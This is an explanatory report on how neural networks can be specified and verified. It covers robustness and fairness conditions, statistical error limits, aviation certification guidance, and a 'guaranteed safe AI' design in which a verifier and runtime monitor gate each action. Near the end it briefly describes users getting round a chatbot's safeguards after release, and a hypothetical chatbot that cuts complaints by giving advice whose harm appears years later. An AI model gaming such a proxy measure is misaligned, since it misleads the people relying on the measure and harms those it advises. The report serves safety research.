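Even a condition this simple is easy to get wrong. Boetius and Leue's printed formula requires x′ᵢ to be at least xᵢ but omits the requirement that the other inputs be equal. Two inputs with the same xᵢ must then give the same output, even if they differ elsewhere. A network that allowed for a wet road when estimating braking distance would violate this formula, and the verifier would find a valid counterexample even though the formula is not the intended specification.

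### Comparing inputs anywhere

Verifiers are built to examine one input at a time, but a global specification needs two. Boetius and Leue get round this by building a larger network. A small network at the front generates every permitted pair of inputs, two copies of the network under test process them, and another small network at the end checks the two outputs. The combined network has one input condition and one output condition, so an existing tool such as α,β-CROWN could handle it. Boetius and Leue ran no experiments, but they point out that verifiers could not handle global robustness in 2017 and that other researchers have since verified it.

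The obvious way to write global robustness is useless. It would require any two inputs within a distance δ to get the same label. But anybody can turn a photograph of a cat into one of a ship through a long series of tiny changes, and if no single step may change the label, the network has to call the ship a cat. The only networks that pass are those that always give the same answer. One repair is to limit how far the scores may move:

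‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ε whenever ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ,

where f(x) now stands for the list of scores. Another gives the network an extra answer, "not stable here", for inputs near a boundary between labels. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a third version, which excuses changes of label only near such a boundary.

The condition above covers more inputs, but it no longer includes a reference input with a known label, so meeting it does not show that the network's labels are correct. If a network meets the condition and its scores for "cat" and "dog" are swapped, every distance between outputs stays the same. The swapped network therefore meets the condition too, even though it is wrong about every cat and dog that the original got right.

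### Fairness

Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of fairness in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*. Group fairness requires the people who receive each decision to have the same make-up as the population. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar decisions. Both are hard to specify for a verifier. Group fairness depends on who applies, which is a fact about the population, not the network. Individual fairness needs a measure of similarity between people, which raises the same difficulty as measuring similarity between pictures.

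A narrower version avoids both problems. Let a and b be any two values of a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, and let z be everything else the network receives. Dependency fairness requires

f(a, z) = f(b, z) for all a, b and z.

A network that decides on loans would have to treat two applicants alike if their files differed only in recorded ethnicity. According to Boetius and Leue, Caterina Urban and colleagues showed in 2020 that a verifier can prove this kind of fairness for all inputs.

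A network that rejects every applicant meets the condition. Boetius and Leue call the condition overly simplistic because a network that never receives the attribute also meets it. That network could still infer an applicant's likely ethnicity from a postcode and base its decision on it.

Fairness also differs from the other conditions here because a correct network does not always meet it. If the right dose of a drug depends on the patient's sex, a network that prescribes the right dose violates dependency fairness with respect to sex. So people have to decide for each task whether to include fairness in the specification.

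### The cost of a mistake

A car's vision system can probably mistake a dog for a cat without doing any harm, but it had better not mistake a tree for another car. With this example, Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, argue for a condition on the expected cost of an error. Let i be the true label of the reference input x, d(i, j) the cost of answering j instead, and P(j | x′) the probability that the network gives to j. For a chosen limit c, the condition is

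Σⱼ d(i, j) · P(j | x′) ≤ c for every x′ in the ball around x.

They tried it on CIFAR-10. They took the costs from WordNet, a database of how word meanings are related, and set c at 0.23 so that vehicles would count as similar to other vehicles and animals to other animals. Two networks had about the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but the verifier proved the condition for 93.5% of the test images with one and 84.3% with the other. For distances up to 6/255, under 0.9% of the images had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

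Unlike global robustness, this condition uses the true label, but it deliberately allows some mistakes. A network that classifies every lorry as a ship would pass if the cost of that confusion is at most 0.23. Closeness in meaning is also a poor guide to harm, since edible and poisonous mushrooms are close in meaning. For a real system, people would have to set the costs themselves, and there are 90 possible confusions among ten labels and almost a million among ImageNet's thousand.

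Qin and colleagues took another condition from physics. They trained networks to predict how a pendulum with friction moves from one moment to the next. Such a pendulum can only lose energy, so a network's prediction should satisfy

E(next state) ≤ E(present state), with E = mgh + ½ml²ω²,

where m is the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, h the height, l the length and ω the angular velocity. Nobody has to label anything to use this condition. For small balls around the test states, the verifier proved it in 64% of cases for one network and 35% for another. When both networks then predicted 200 steps in a row, the first followed the true motion closely and came to rest, while the second kept swinging. Its training had included a penalty for breaking the energy rule, so its better score is no surprise, but the long run shows that the rule had something to do with predicting well.

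A network that predicts the pendulum will hang motionless in mid-air, wherever it is, also meets the condition, because the energy never rises.

A third condition, for a program that adds up handwritten amounts, limits the expected error in the sum of two digits to 1. Misreadings that cancel out do not count, so a network that reads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s still gets that sum right.

For lack of a definition of a reasonable input, Qin and colleagues verified all these conditions only in small balls around test examples.

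### Regions taken from the network

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) report that such balls, certified around the MNIST training images, contain 0% of the test set. They measured the distance between images of the same digit by the largest change in any pixel. For every digit, even the closest pair was much further apart than 0.05, the largest ε that the 2021 verification contest used for these networks. For one handwritten 1 in the test set, the nearest training image was 0.53 away. Changing that training image by 0.2 was enough to make the network read it as an 8, so no valid certificate around it could reach the test image.

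They therefore define regions by what happens inside the network. For any image, each ReLU unit is either on (its output is positive) or off. Their program runs the network on all the training images of a digit, say 1, and lists the units that are on for at least 99% of them and the units that are off for at least 99%. The two lists together are the activation pattern for that digit. Units on neither list may do anything. The region consists of every input, near a known image or not, that produces the pattern, and the verifier tries to prove that

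f(x) = i for every x that follows the pattern for label i.

The proof is still needed, because inputs with the same pattern can get different labels. In the small network from earlier, both units are on throughout the infinite wedge where x₁ is greater than |x₂|. The points (1, 0) and (0.2, 0) are both in this wedge, but the network labels the first "positive" and the second "not positive".

The threshold of 99% is adjustable. Lowering it puts more units on the lists, so fewer inputs follow the pattern. For the digit 1, the test set gave these counts:

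| Threshold | 1s that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 |
| 99% | 959 | 0 |
| 95% | 456 | 0 |
| 90% | 126 | 0 |

At 99%, the verifier proved that the network answers "1" throughout the region, which contains 84% of the 1s in the test set. The paper's abstract gives 84% as the figure for all of MNIST, but it applies only to the digit 1. The counts for all ten digits add up to 7,815 of the 10,000 test images, and another 24 images follow the pattern of a digit other than their label. Geng and colleagues report a proof over the whole image space only for the digit 1. They also proved that no input can follow the 99% patterns of two different digits.

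The method was less effective on photographs. Geng and colleagues took seven CIFAR-10 images around which the network was known to be unstable, and tried to rule out one wrong label for each. With a 90% pattern added to the input condition, the verifier succeeded for three of the seven at ε = 0.12.

### Does such a region specify anything?

Geng and colleagues suggest that the verified pattern is, to some extent, a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. But the pattern comes from the network's own units, so it may only describe what the network does, not what it should do.

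A thought experiment supports this objection. Suppose somebody swaps the labels of all the 1s and 7s before training, and the network learns them. The program collects the images labelled "7", which show 1s, and finds their pattern. The verifier proves that the network answers "7" throughout the region. Every step succeeds, yet the network is wrong about every 1 and 7. The same would happen with the X-ray networks that relied on chest drains, since the pattern for "ill" would include whichever units respond to a drain. Correctly labelled test images would reveal the swap, but they would also do so in ordinary testing.

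The proof adds little for a single image, because checking whether the image follows the pattern requires running the network on it, which already gives the label. The pattern also does not make the network more stable. The altered 1 that the network classifies as an 8 still exists, but it lies outside the region.

The condition still tests something, because the proof can fail. With the 100% pattern, the verifier found inputs within 0.2 of the handwritten 1 that followed the pattern for 1 but that the network labeled differently. A developer would want to know about this inconsistency inside the network. A pattern could also be used to flag inputs that deserve less trust. Among the test images that followed one of the 99% patterns, people had given a different label to only about 0.3%, so a user might trust the network more on those images than on the rest. This evidence comes entirely from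 the human labels and not from the proof.

Sometimes the pattern and the label disagree and the label looks wrong. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that matches the pattern for 1, and suggest that the data are at fault. They could only judge this by looking at the image, so their own judgement served as the oracle for the correct label.

### What people can still recognise

If human judgement determines the correct answer, engineers can also measure how much an input can be distorted before people's judgements change. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a requirement that changes which do not affect people's decisions should not affect the network's either.

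They showed pictures to about 2,000 people for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car in them. For each of eight kinds of distortion, they used 1,000 pairs of an original and a distorted picture, and five people judged each picture. They measured the strength of a distortion on a scale from 0, where it is invisible or does no harm, to 1, where no visual information survives. The scale comes from research on image quality and follows human perception better than a count of pixel changes does. The limit for each distortion is the point where people's performance fell by a statistically significant amount:

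| Distortion | People's accuracy holds up to | People's answers stay the same up to |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Random noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Colour shift | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

These limits are far wider than a perturbation ball. They are based on observing where people begin to fail, which gives some evidence for the premise that the true answer stays the same. But each limit is an average over many pictures, so a distortion within the limit can still make a particular car unrecognisable. The limits for spotting cars also may not suit a harder task.

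The requirement on accuracy is

accuracy on distorted pictures within the limit ≥ accuracy on the originals.

A second requirement, which needs no labels, concerns how often the network keeps its answer. Hu and colleagues tested 13 networks on random samples of distorted pictures. None met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. Under random noise, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, fell only from 99.5% to 99.1%. The accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

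The test is stricter for networks than for people. People pass unless their accuracy drops significantly, but a network passes only if there is 95% confidence that its accuracy has not dropped at all. A near miss like ResNet-50's is therefore weak evidence that people see better through noise. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a later study with 14 distortions, did find a larger gap between networks and people than earlier tests had shown.

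An illustration by Hu and colleagues includes a network that meets the accuracy requirement even though it mislabels most pictures. It correctly labels one of three original pictures and a third of the brightened or darkened versions, so its accuracy does not fall when the pictures are altered.

### Languages for writing conditions

Most of these conditions fit on one line of mathematics, but verifiers need them written out at much greater length. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a stability condition for one small image takes a couple of thousand lines in the original version of VNN-LIB, because the language cannot refer to all the pixels at once. That version also needs special tools to express conditions on pairs of inputs. They argue that verification has become as much a programming language problem as an algorithmic one.

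CAISAR, the platform that Alberti and colleagues built at the French research institute CEA-List, lets people write such conditions in a compact language and translates them for nine verification tools. For example, a user can require in nine lines that two networks' outputs differ by at most 0.125 for every input of five numbers between 0 and 1. CAISAR turns the parts that a verifier cannot process, such as subtracting one output from the other, into extra layers of a single combined network. Boetius and Leue's construction for pairs of inputs works similarly.

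A tool may not be able to prove a condition that can be written down. Every verifier that Alberti and colleagues tried on that nine-line condition ran out of time.

The collision-avoidance networks show why the translation matters. One of their properties requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is distant and slow. But the network's output has to be multiplied by about 373.95 and increased by 7.52 to recover the original scale, so the verifier receives a limit of 3.991. An engineer who reads 3.991 in a file cannot easily tell whether it is right. CAISAR accepts the original limit of 1,500 and adds the rescaling to the network as extra steps.

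Those extra steps make verification harder. The verifier PyRAT proved six of ten properties in the rescaled form but only two in the original units before time ran out. Another tool reported counterexamples to three properties that actually hold. This error was easy to spot because CAISAR sends the same specification to several tools.

Cordeiro and colleagues call the distance between the two forms the embedding gap. People care about aircraft, applicants and pedestrians, but a verifier handles only lists of numbers. Let e be the function that turns a real situation into the network's input, and u the function that turns the network's output back into a decision. A proof about a complete system then needs three parts:

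1. The network f has some property of its numbers.
2. Any network with that property makes u(f(e(situation))) behave as required.
3. If that behaves as required, so does the whole system.

A verifier supplies only the first part. The second can go wrong even for a yes-or-no question. If 0 stands for "no" and 1 for "yes", a verifier usually checks the whole range from 0 to 1, because checking the two values separately takes longer. It may then report a counterexample at 0.37, which means neither "yes" nor "no". Cordeiro and colleagues know of only one language, Vehicle, that lets users state e and u in the specification. Vehicle can also pass the result to a general-purpose proof assistant, where people can prove the third part.

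A better specification language can catch some mistakes, such as a condition written for five inputs when the network has six. But it could not have caught the omission in Boetius and Leue's formula for monotonicity, because the formula is well-formed and only its meaning is wrong.

For the collision-avoidance networks, e is a subtraction and a division for each input, which anyone who knows the constants can write down. For a network that takes photographs as input, e is the observation process, and engineers can state it in Vehicle only if they have a model of the scene and the camera.

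## Can test data and statistics stand in for a specification?

Nobody can write a formula that gives the correct label for every photograph, but people can label photographs by looking at them. Developers therefore define the task with labelled examples and keep some of them out of training as a test set, to estimate how often the network is wrong.

What they want to know is the error rate,

p = P(f(x) ≠ O(x)),

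which is the probability that the network gives a wrong answer to an input drawn at random from those it will meet in use. Unlike stability, the error rate compares the network with the truth, but a low rate still allows mistakes and does not reveal which inputs cause them.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a network answers all n test inputs correctly. If its true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 10,000 tests, a network with an error rate of 0.1% would have a clean run only about once in 22,000 attempts, but a network with an error rate of 0.01% would have one 37% of the time. The clean run is therefore strong evidence against the higher rate and hardly any against the lower one. The usual limit is the rate at which a clean run would have a probability of 5%:

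(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a network makes no errors in 10,000 tests, the result supports an error rate below 0.03%, with 95% confidence. The 95% refers to the reliability of the method, which means that a tester who always calculates limits this way will set a limit below the true error rate at most 5% of the time.

A few errors loosen the limit without making it useless:

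| Errors in 10,000 tests | 95% limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030% |
| 1 | 0.047% |
| 5 | 0.105% |
| 10 | 0.170% |
| 1,646 | 17.1% |

The last row is the standard-width CIFAR-10 network that had the higher certified accuracy at ε = 2/255.

This method has a great advantage over a verifier because the limit it calculates does not depend on the size of the network, and the tester doesn't need to see the weights. However, the calculation relies on several assumptions that a proof does not need.

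The statistical limit on the error rate assumes that the labels are correct. If people mislabel one test input in 1,000, a test run with no observed errors supports a limit of 0.13% instead of 0.03%, and more tests cannot lower it below 0.1%.

The tests must also be independent. Ten thousand frames from 100 landing videos are mostly near-copies, so a cautious tester would count them as 100 tests, which support a limit of only 3%. Choosing the best of many networks on the same test set also invalidates the calculation, and Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers in certified training commonly tune their methods this way.

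Finally, the test inputs must come from the same source as the inputs in use. Even when they do, a situation that arises once in 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of never appearing in the test set. The network could fail every time it arises and still meet the limit of 0.03%.

### A billion flight hours

For large aircraft, regulators set a maximum rate for each kind of failure based on its worst possible effect. A catastrophic failure, one that could destroy the aircraft, must occur less than once per billion flight hours on average. The table shows how much failure-free flying the 3/n rule would require and the software level engineers normally assign to a function with such failures.

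| Worst effect | Software level | Permitted rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |

A low error rate per image does not help much. A network that processes ten images a second gives 36,000 answers an hour, so an error rate of 0.03% means about 11 wrong answers an hour. Most of them may do no harm, because the system can compare each image with the ones before it. But a low sun that causes one wrong answer will probably cause the next one too, so an engineer cannot calculate the chance of several wrong answers in a row by multiplying the error rates for each image.

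Using two different networks raises the same difficulty. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Testing would then take only 300,000 hours per network. But independence is an assumption, and testing directly that the two fail together less than once per billion hours again takes three billion hours.

Instead of testing ordinary flight software for billions of hours, its makers write down what it must do and trace every piece of code to one of these requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this does not work for networks. Nobody can trace a weight to a requirement. Checking that tests have exercised all the code also becomes meaningless, because every input exercises every unit to some degree, so a single test can achieve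 100% coverage. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar change in safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Without stable right answers to test against, these arguments rely less on deduction and more on statistics.

### Returning several answers

A system can also return a set of answers and guarantee how often the right one is in it. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the late 1990s, does this for any trained classifier:

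1. Set aside n labelled examples that the network did not train on.
2. Give each example a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the right label.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and let q be the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input, calculate the score that each possible label would have, and return every label whose score is at most q.

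With 99 examples and a miss rate of 10%, q is the 90th lowest score. If q is 0.8, the system returns every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.2. For example, if the network gives a picture 0.55 for "cat", 0.3 for "fox" and 0.1 for "dog", the system returns "cat or fox".

If the new input comes from the same source as the 99 examples, the score of its right label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score is at most q if it is in one of the lowest 90 places, so the set contains the right label with probability at least 90%.

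A bad network gets the same guarantee with larger sets of labels, and a set of every label always contains the right one. The 90% is also an average, so the set could contain the right label for every ordinary cat and miss it for every hairless one, as long as hairless cats are rare enough. A tiny miss rate again needs a huge number of examples. For one miss in a billion, if there are fewer than about a billion examples, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, so the system would have to return every label.

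The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling those used for calibration. A network might recognise lung disease by the chest drain used to treat it. At a hospital where most of the ill patients have drains, conformal prediction can give short lists of diagnoses that contain the right one 90% of the time. At another hospital, where doctors take the X-ray before they insert the drain, the lists may be just as short but usually omit the right diagnosis.

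### Models that prove their answers

All these guarantees are averages, so they don't show whether any particular answer is right. In *Models that prove their own correctness*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum propose training a model to supply a proof with each answer. A separate program checks the proof, and may send the model queries before accepting or rejecting it.

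For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the largest whole number that divides both, answers 53 and adds the equation 212 − 159 = 53. The checker confirms that 53 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. For other pairs a and b, the proof consists of two integers u and v for which ua + vb equals the answer.

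For every input, the checker is guaranteed to reject a wrong answer, except perhaps with a tiny probability, however the model behaves. How often the model produces an acceptable proof is still known only statistically, but when it fails to, the user gets no answer instead of a wrong one.

Like proof checkers in mathematics, such a program needs an exact definition of a right answer, so the approach does not help with tasks that lack one, such as recognising cats.

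### What European regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out what it expects from developers in a March 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The paper's central idea is learning assurance, which means that developers must find and correct errors in the data and the training as well as in the code. The paper covers networks that assist people or act under their supervision, and whose weights don't change after approval.

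EASA mainly avoids the billion-hour problem, partly by refusing to accept machine learning in airborne software at levels A and B, the top two rows of the table above.

For networks that remain eligible, EASA wants a limit on the gap between the error rate in development and the error rate in operation. Learning theory offers one that depends only on the training data and the design of the network:

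gap < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails. The number d, called the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs to which networks of this design can attach two labels in every possible combination. If d is a million, ten million examples give a limit of 55 percentage points, which is useless. A billion examples give 9 points. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large networks without an unreasonable amount of data. For the time being it points developers to limits based on a large separate test set, where the complexity of the network does not matter.

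The guidance is still changing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA (2026) has released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds operations with no person present and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

### Operating conditions

Any statement about future inputs needs a description of the conditions in which the network will operate. EASA asks for this description at two levels. The operational domain covers the whole system and includes conditions such as weather and geography. The operational design domain covers the part that contains the network, and lists parameters with a range for each. Some of these parameters concern the sensor, such as camera contrast or blur from vibration. The permitted range of one parameter may depend on the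 value of another. Experts then review whether the parameters and ranges are correct and complete.

This list resembles the state space in Yang and Rinard's method, but EASA does not ask for an accompanying observation process. The list can specify that the sun is between 5 and 60 degrees above the horizon, but a computer can't calculate from that the image the camera will produce. The labelled images have to connect the listed conditions to what the camera records, so their quality matters a great deal.

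### Correct, complete and representative data

EASA turns Hains and colleagues' question, whether the reference data are correct and complete, into a set of separate checks.

To make the labels correct, developers write rules for labelling, review them, and verify that the labels follow them. They also look for errors caused by the sensors, by relying on a single source, and by removing supposedly faulty data. These checks are less likely to catch a mistake in the rules, because every careful labeller will repeat it.

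To check that a data set is complete, EASA suggests dividing the range of each parameter into steps, which divides the domain into boxes, and counting the examples in each box. Five parameters with ten steps each give 100,000 boxes, and ten parameters give ten billion. Even one example in every box would be weak evidence. To support a claim that the error rate is below 0.03% in each of the 100,000 boxes, a developer would need 10,000 tests without an error in each box, or a billion in total.

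Another method compresses the data into two or three dimensions and plots the result so people can look for empty areas. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a two-year research project, offers a grid to help developers choose among such methods. But EASA concedes that developers must judge completeness case by case, which usually takes extensive expert work.

Data are representative if they follow the same distribution as the inputs in operation. For a single parameter, such as the time of day, a standard statistical test can compare the two distributions. EASA warns that this may not be thorough enough for images, because nobody can list all the possible backgrounds. It suggests using a program that estimates whether a whole data set comes from the intended domain. That program also needs testing, partly on data from outside the domain, and somebody has to think of what those data should contain.

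Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If one landing in 10,000 takes place in a snowstorm, a representative set of 10,000 landings contains about one snowstorm, which is too few to test how the network handles snow. Adding 1,000 snowstorm landings makes the set more complete but less representative, so the developer can no longer apply the 3/n rule to the whole set. The developer can instead calculate separate failure-rate limits for snow and for other weather and weight each by how often that weather occurs, but this requires knowing how often it snows.

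EASA has set these objectives, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet them.

### The role of stability proofs

EASA requires developers to verify that a trained network is stable throughout its operating conditions, including at the edges. This is one of many objectives, separate from those on data and test performance, so a stable network with a poor test result would not qualify. The size of the perturbations should reflect the operating conditions. For instance, measured sensor noise is a better basis for choosing ε than the customary 8/255.

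EASA calls formal methods promising for bad conditions such as fog and snow, but adds that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". A verifier can certify a ball around each sampled input, but the objective covers the whole domain. EASA also suggests using formal methods to find inputs that make the network fail, so that developers can add them to the training data.

In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu describe a way to certify larger regions. A program groups the labelled data into clusters, each with a single label, and a verifier calculates how far from each cluster's centre the network's answer stays the same. During operation, the system could place more trust in inputs that fall inside these regions. A cluster is stronger evidence than one reference input because it contains several examples with the same label. But the method still assumes that the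 true answer stays the same between those examples. The centre also has no label of its own, because it is an average of the examples, which for photographs is a blurred image.

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* presents a joint report with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace on opportunities to use formal methods in learning assurance. Collins Aerospace (2023) describes the test case, a network that estimates how much longer a part will last, and proposes formal methods as a way to meet several of EASA's objectives. Such a task is easier to specify than image recognition because the right answer becomes known when the part fails, and engineers can write conditions such as "more wear never lengthens the estimate".

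An early American case had an even better standard to work from. Collins developed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, who remain free to ignore it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the company and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) formally agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules, including the operating conditions, the training data and the test results. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. That algorithm can provide the right answer for any input the developers choose, so it can serve as a standard for the network, as the table does for the collision-avoidance networks. EASA ideally wants test data from the real world, but when a network stands in for a trusted model, all the test data may come from that model.

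### The unfinished standard

Aircraft makers want one standard that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic accept. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it. It will be called both ARP6983 and ED-324. A first ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. That date has passed, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

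SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The committee thus accepts an error rate in place of a proof of correctness. The standard's first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled data before deployment, and only up to level C.

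The FAA worries that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network and gives too little attention to how the finished one behaves. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants evidence about the deployed network, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, and how much that output changes when the input does. It also wants data covering the whole range of valid inputs, since the data define the intended behaviour.

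### How far the data can be trusted

Statistics can largely settle whether the labels are correct. If independent experts recheck 3,000 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes, the rate of labelling errors is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The experts could all share a mistaken view, but this is a minor concern for a task such as marking a runway in a photograph.

The question about complete data remains largely open. A regulator can check that the data cover every parameter on the list, but the list depends on what the experts thought to include. Few experts would have listed the font of a hospital's text annotations as a parameter for chest X-rays. A data set could cover every listed age, disease and scanner, and a network trained on it could still learn to rely on the font.

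Some omissions will appear only in use. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, therefore suggests asking developers how they will detect changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. Operation also provides more tests. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, logs three million hours annually. If no failures occur, about five weeks of flying would support a failure rate below one in 100,000 hours, ten years would support one in 10 million, and a thousand years one in a billion. These hours count only if somebody would have noticed a failure, and only for the network that flew them, so the count restarts after retraining.

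## What would a specification for a general-purpose AI system have to contain?

A collision-avoidance network outputs one of five advisories, and an image classifier outputs one label from a fixed list. A language model builds its answer from short pieces of text called tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even a simple request has far too many acceptable answers to list. If the model can also run programs, send messages or order goods, each output changes the situation it has to respond to next.

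Stability is easy to specify for images, but it is often the wrong requirement for language. "Which of these medicines are safe to take with alcohol?" and the same question with "unsafe" differ by two letters and call for opposite answers. A model that gave the same list both times would be stable but dangerously wrong. A spelling mistake, however, should not change the answer. A useful ball around a question would have to contain only questions with the same meaning, and nobody has a formula for determining which questions those are.

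Whether an answer is acceptable can also depend on what happens afterwards. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. "Take two paracetamol" is good advice for most people with a headache, but not for somebody who has already taken the daily maximum. A condition on the text alone cannot separate the two cases, so the specification would need a detailed model of the world. It could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network's weights. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

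A specification could replace harm with something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute can follow harm closely in normal situations but stop doing so once a system optimises for it. For example, a chatbot could reduce complaints by giving advice whose bad effects take years to appear.

### A gate between the system and the world

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods that they call guaranteed safe AI. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett, who had helped to verify the collision-avoidance networks. Their proposal has three components:

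- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The formal version starts with a world model m, which takes the present state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A set, unlike a single distribution, can cover cases in which nobody knows how likely each outcome is. The specification φ then assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each pair of a policy π (the system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The number might be the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates or bounds φ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range, such as 0.999999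 or more.

The closed-loop proofs for aircraft have the same structure, but they analyse the network itself. Here the verifier can instead check each proposed action, and no action is carried out unless it passes. The AI system proposing the actions can therefore be far too large to analyse.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing too weak for powerful systems. They point out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison makes their proposal look a little stronger than it is, because people agree on what counts as a bridge collapse but not on what counts as a failure of a general-purpose AI system.

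### A proof for one action

Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a town's water tank. The tank holds 400 cubic metres, and the specification requires the volume to stay between 100 and 400 for the next hour. The world model contains these facts:

- The gauge reads 300 cubic metres and is accurate to within 5.
- The pump delivers water at within 5% of the rate it is set to.
- The town uses between 10 and 90 cubic metres an hour.

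The model allows every pattern of use within the range rather than predicting when people will take showers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this approach for human behaviour that is too complex to predict.

The system proposes to pump 80 cubic metres an hour for one hour, so the real rate is between 76 and 84. The volume is highest if the tank starts at 305, the pump delivers 84 and the town uses only 10, which gives 379. It is lowest if the tank starts at 295, the pump delivers 76 and the town uses 90, which gives 281. The volume cannot leave this range at any point during the hour, so the verifier approves the action.

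If the system proposes 120 instead, the highest possible volume is 305 + 126 − 10 = 421, and the verifier rejects the action. At a typical use of 50, the tank would have ended the hour safely at about 370. This method avoids having to predict demand, but it rejects some safe actions.

A burst pipe that drains 500 cubic metres an hour would invalidate the model. The proof for 80 cubic metres an hour would still be logically correct, but the tank would soon be nearly empty. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that compares observations with the model while the system runs, and a trustworthy backup controller. Here, the gauge reading would leave the predicted range within a few minutes.

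They also give a rule for a model that is occasionally wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε in each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and ε = 0.001, this gives 97.6% for a day but only about 0.02% for a year. A 99% guarantee for a year needs an ε of roughly one in a million. By the 3/n rule for test data, supporting that figure would take about 300 years of error-free hourly predictions from one tank, or a few months of them from a thousand similar tanks.

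### Where the specification could come from

The tank's specification is one line long because a volume is a number and the limits are obvious. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible kinds of specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | The judgement of a group of people |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system that nobody can inspect |
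| 3 | Handwritten formal conditions for a few manageable properties |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks define some of the concepts |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI systems write and people audit |
| 6 | Handwritten formal conditions for comprehensive safety |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want in any situation |

The tank example is at level 3. Level 4 resembles the networks that recognise a bend in the road and has the same weakness, since any mistake in the learned concept becomes part of the specification. Level 7 would have to define everything, including what a cat is.

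A computer could also try to learn what people want by observing their choices, but different wishes can explain the same choices, often even with unlimited data. Somebody who always takes the stairs may want exercise or be afraid of lifts, and the two motives call for different help when the stairs are closed.

Another option is a condition stricter than safety requires. Engineers might require, for instance, that the system have no incentive to influence anything outside its task. Such a condition can ensure safety without describing everything people value, but it may also exclude much of what makes the system useful.

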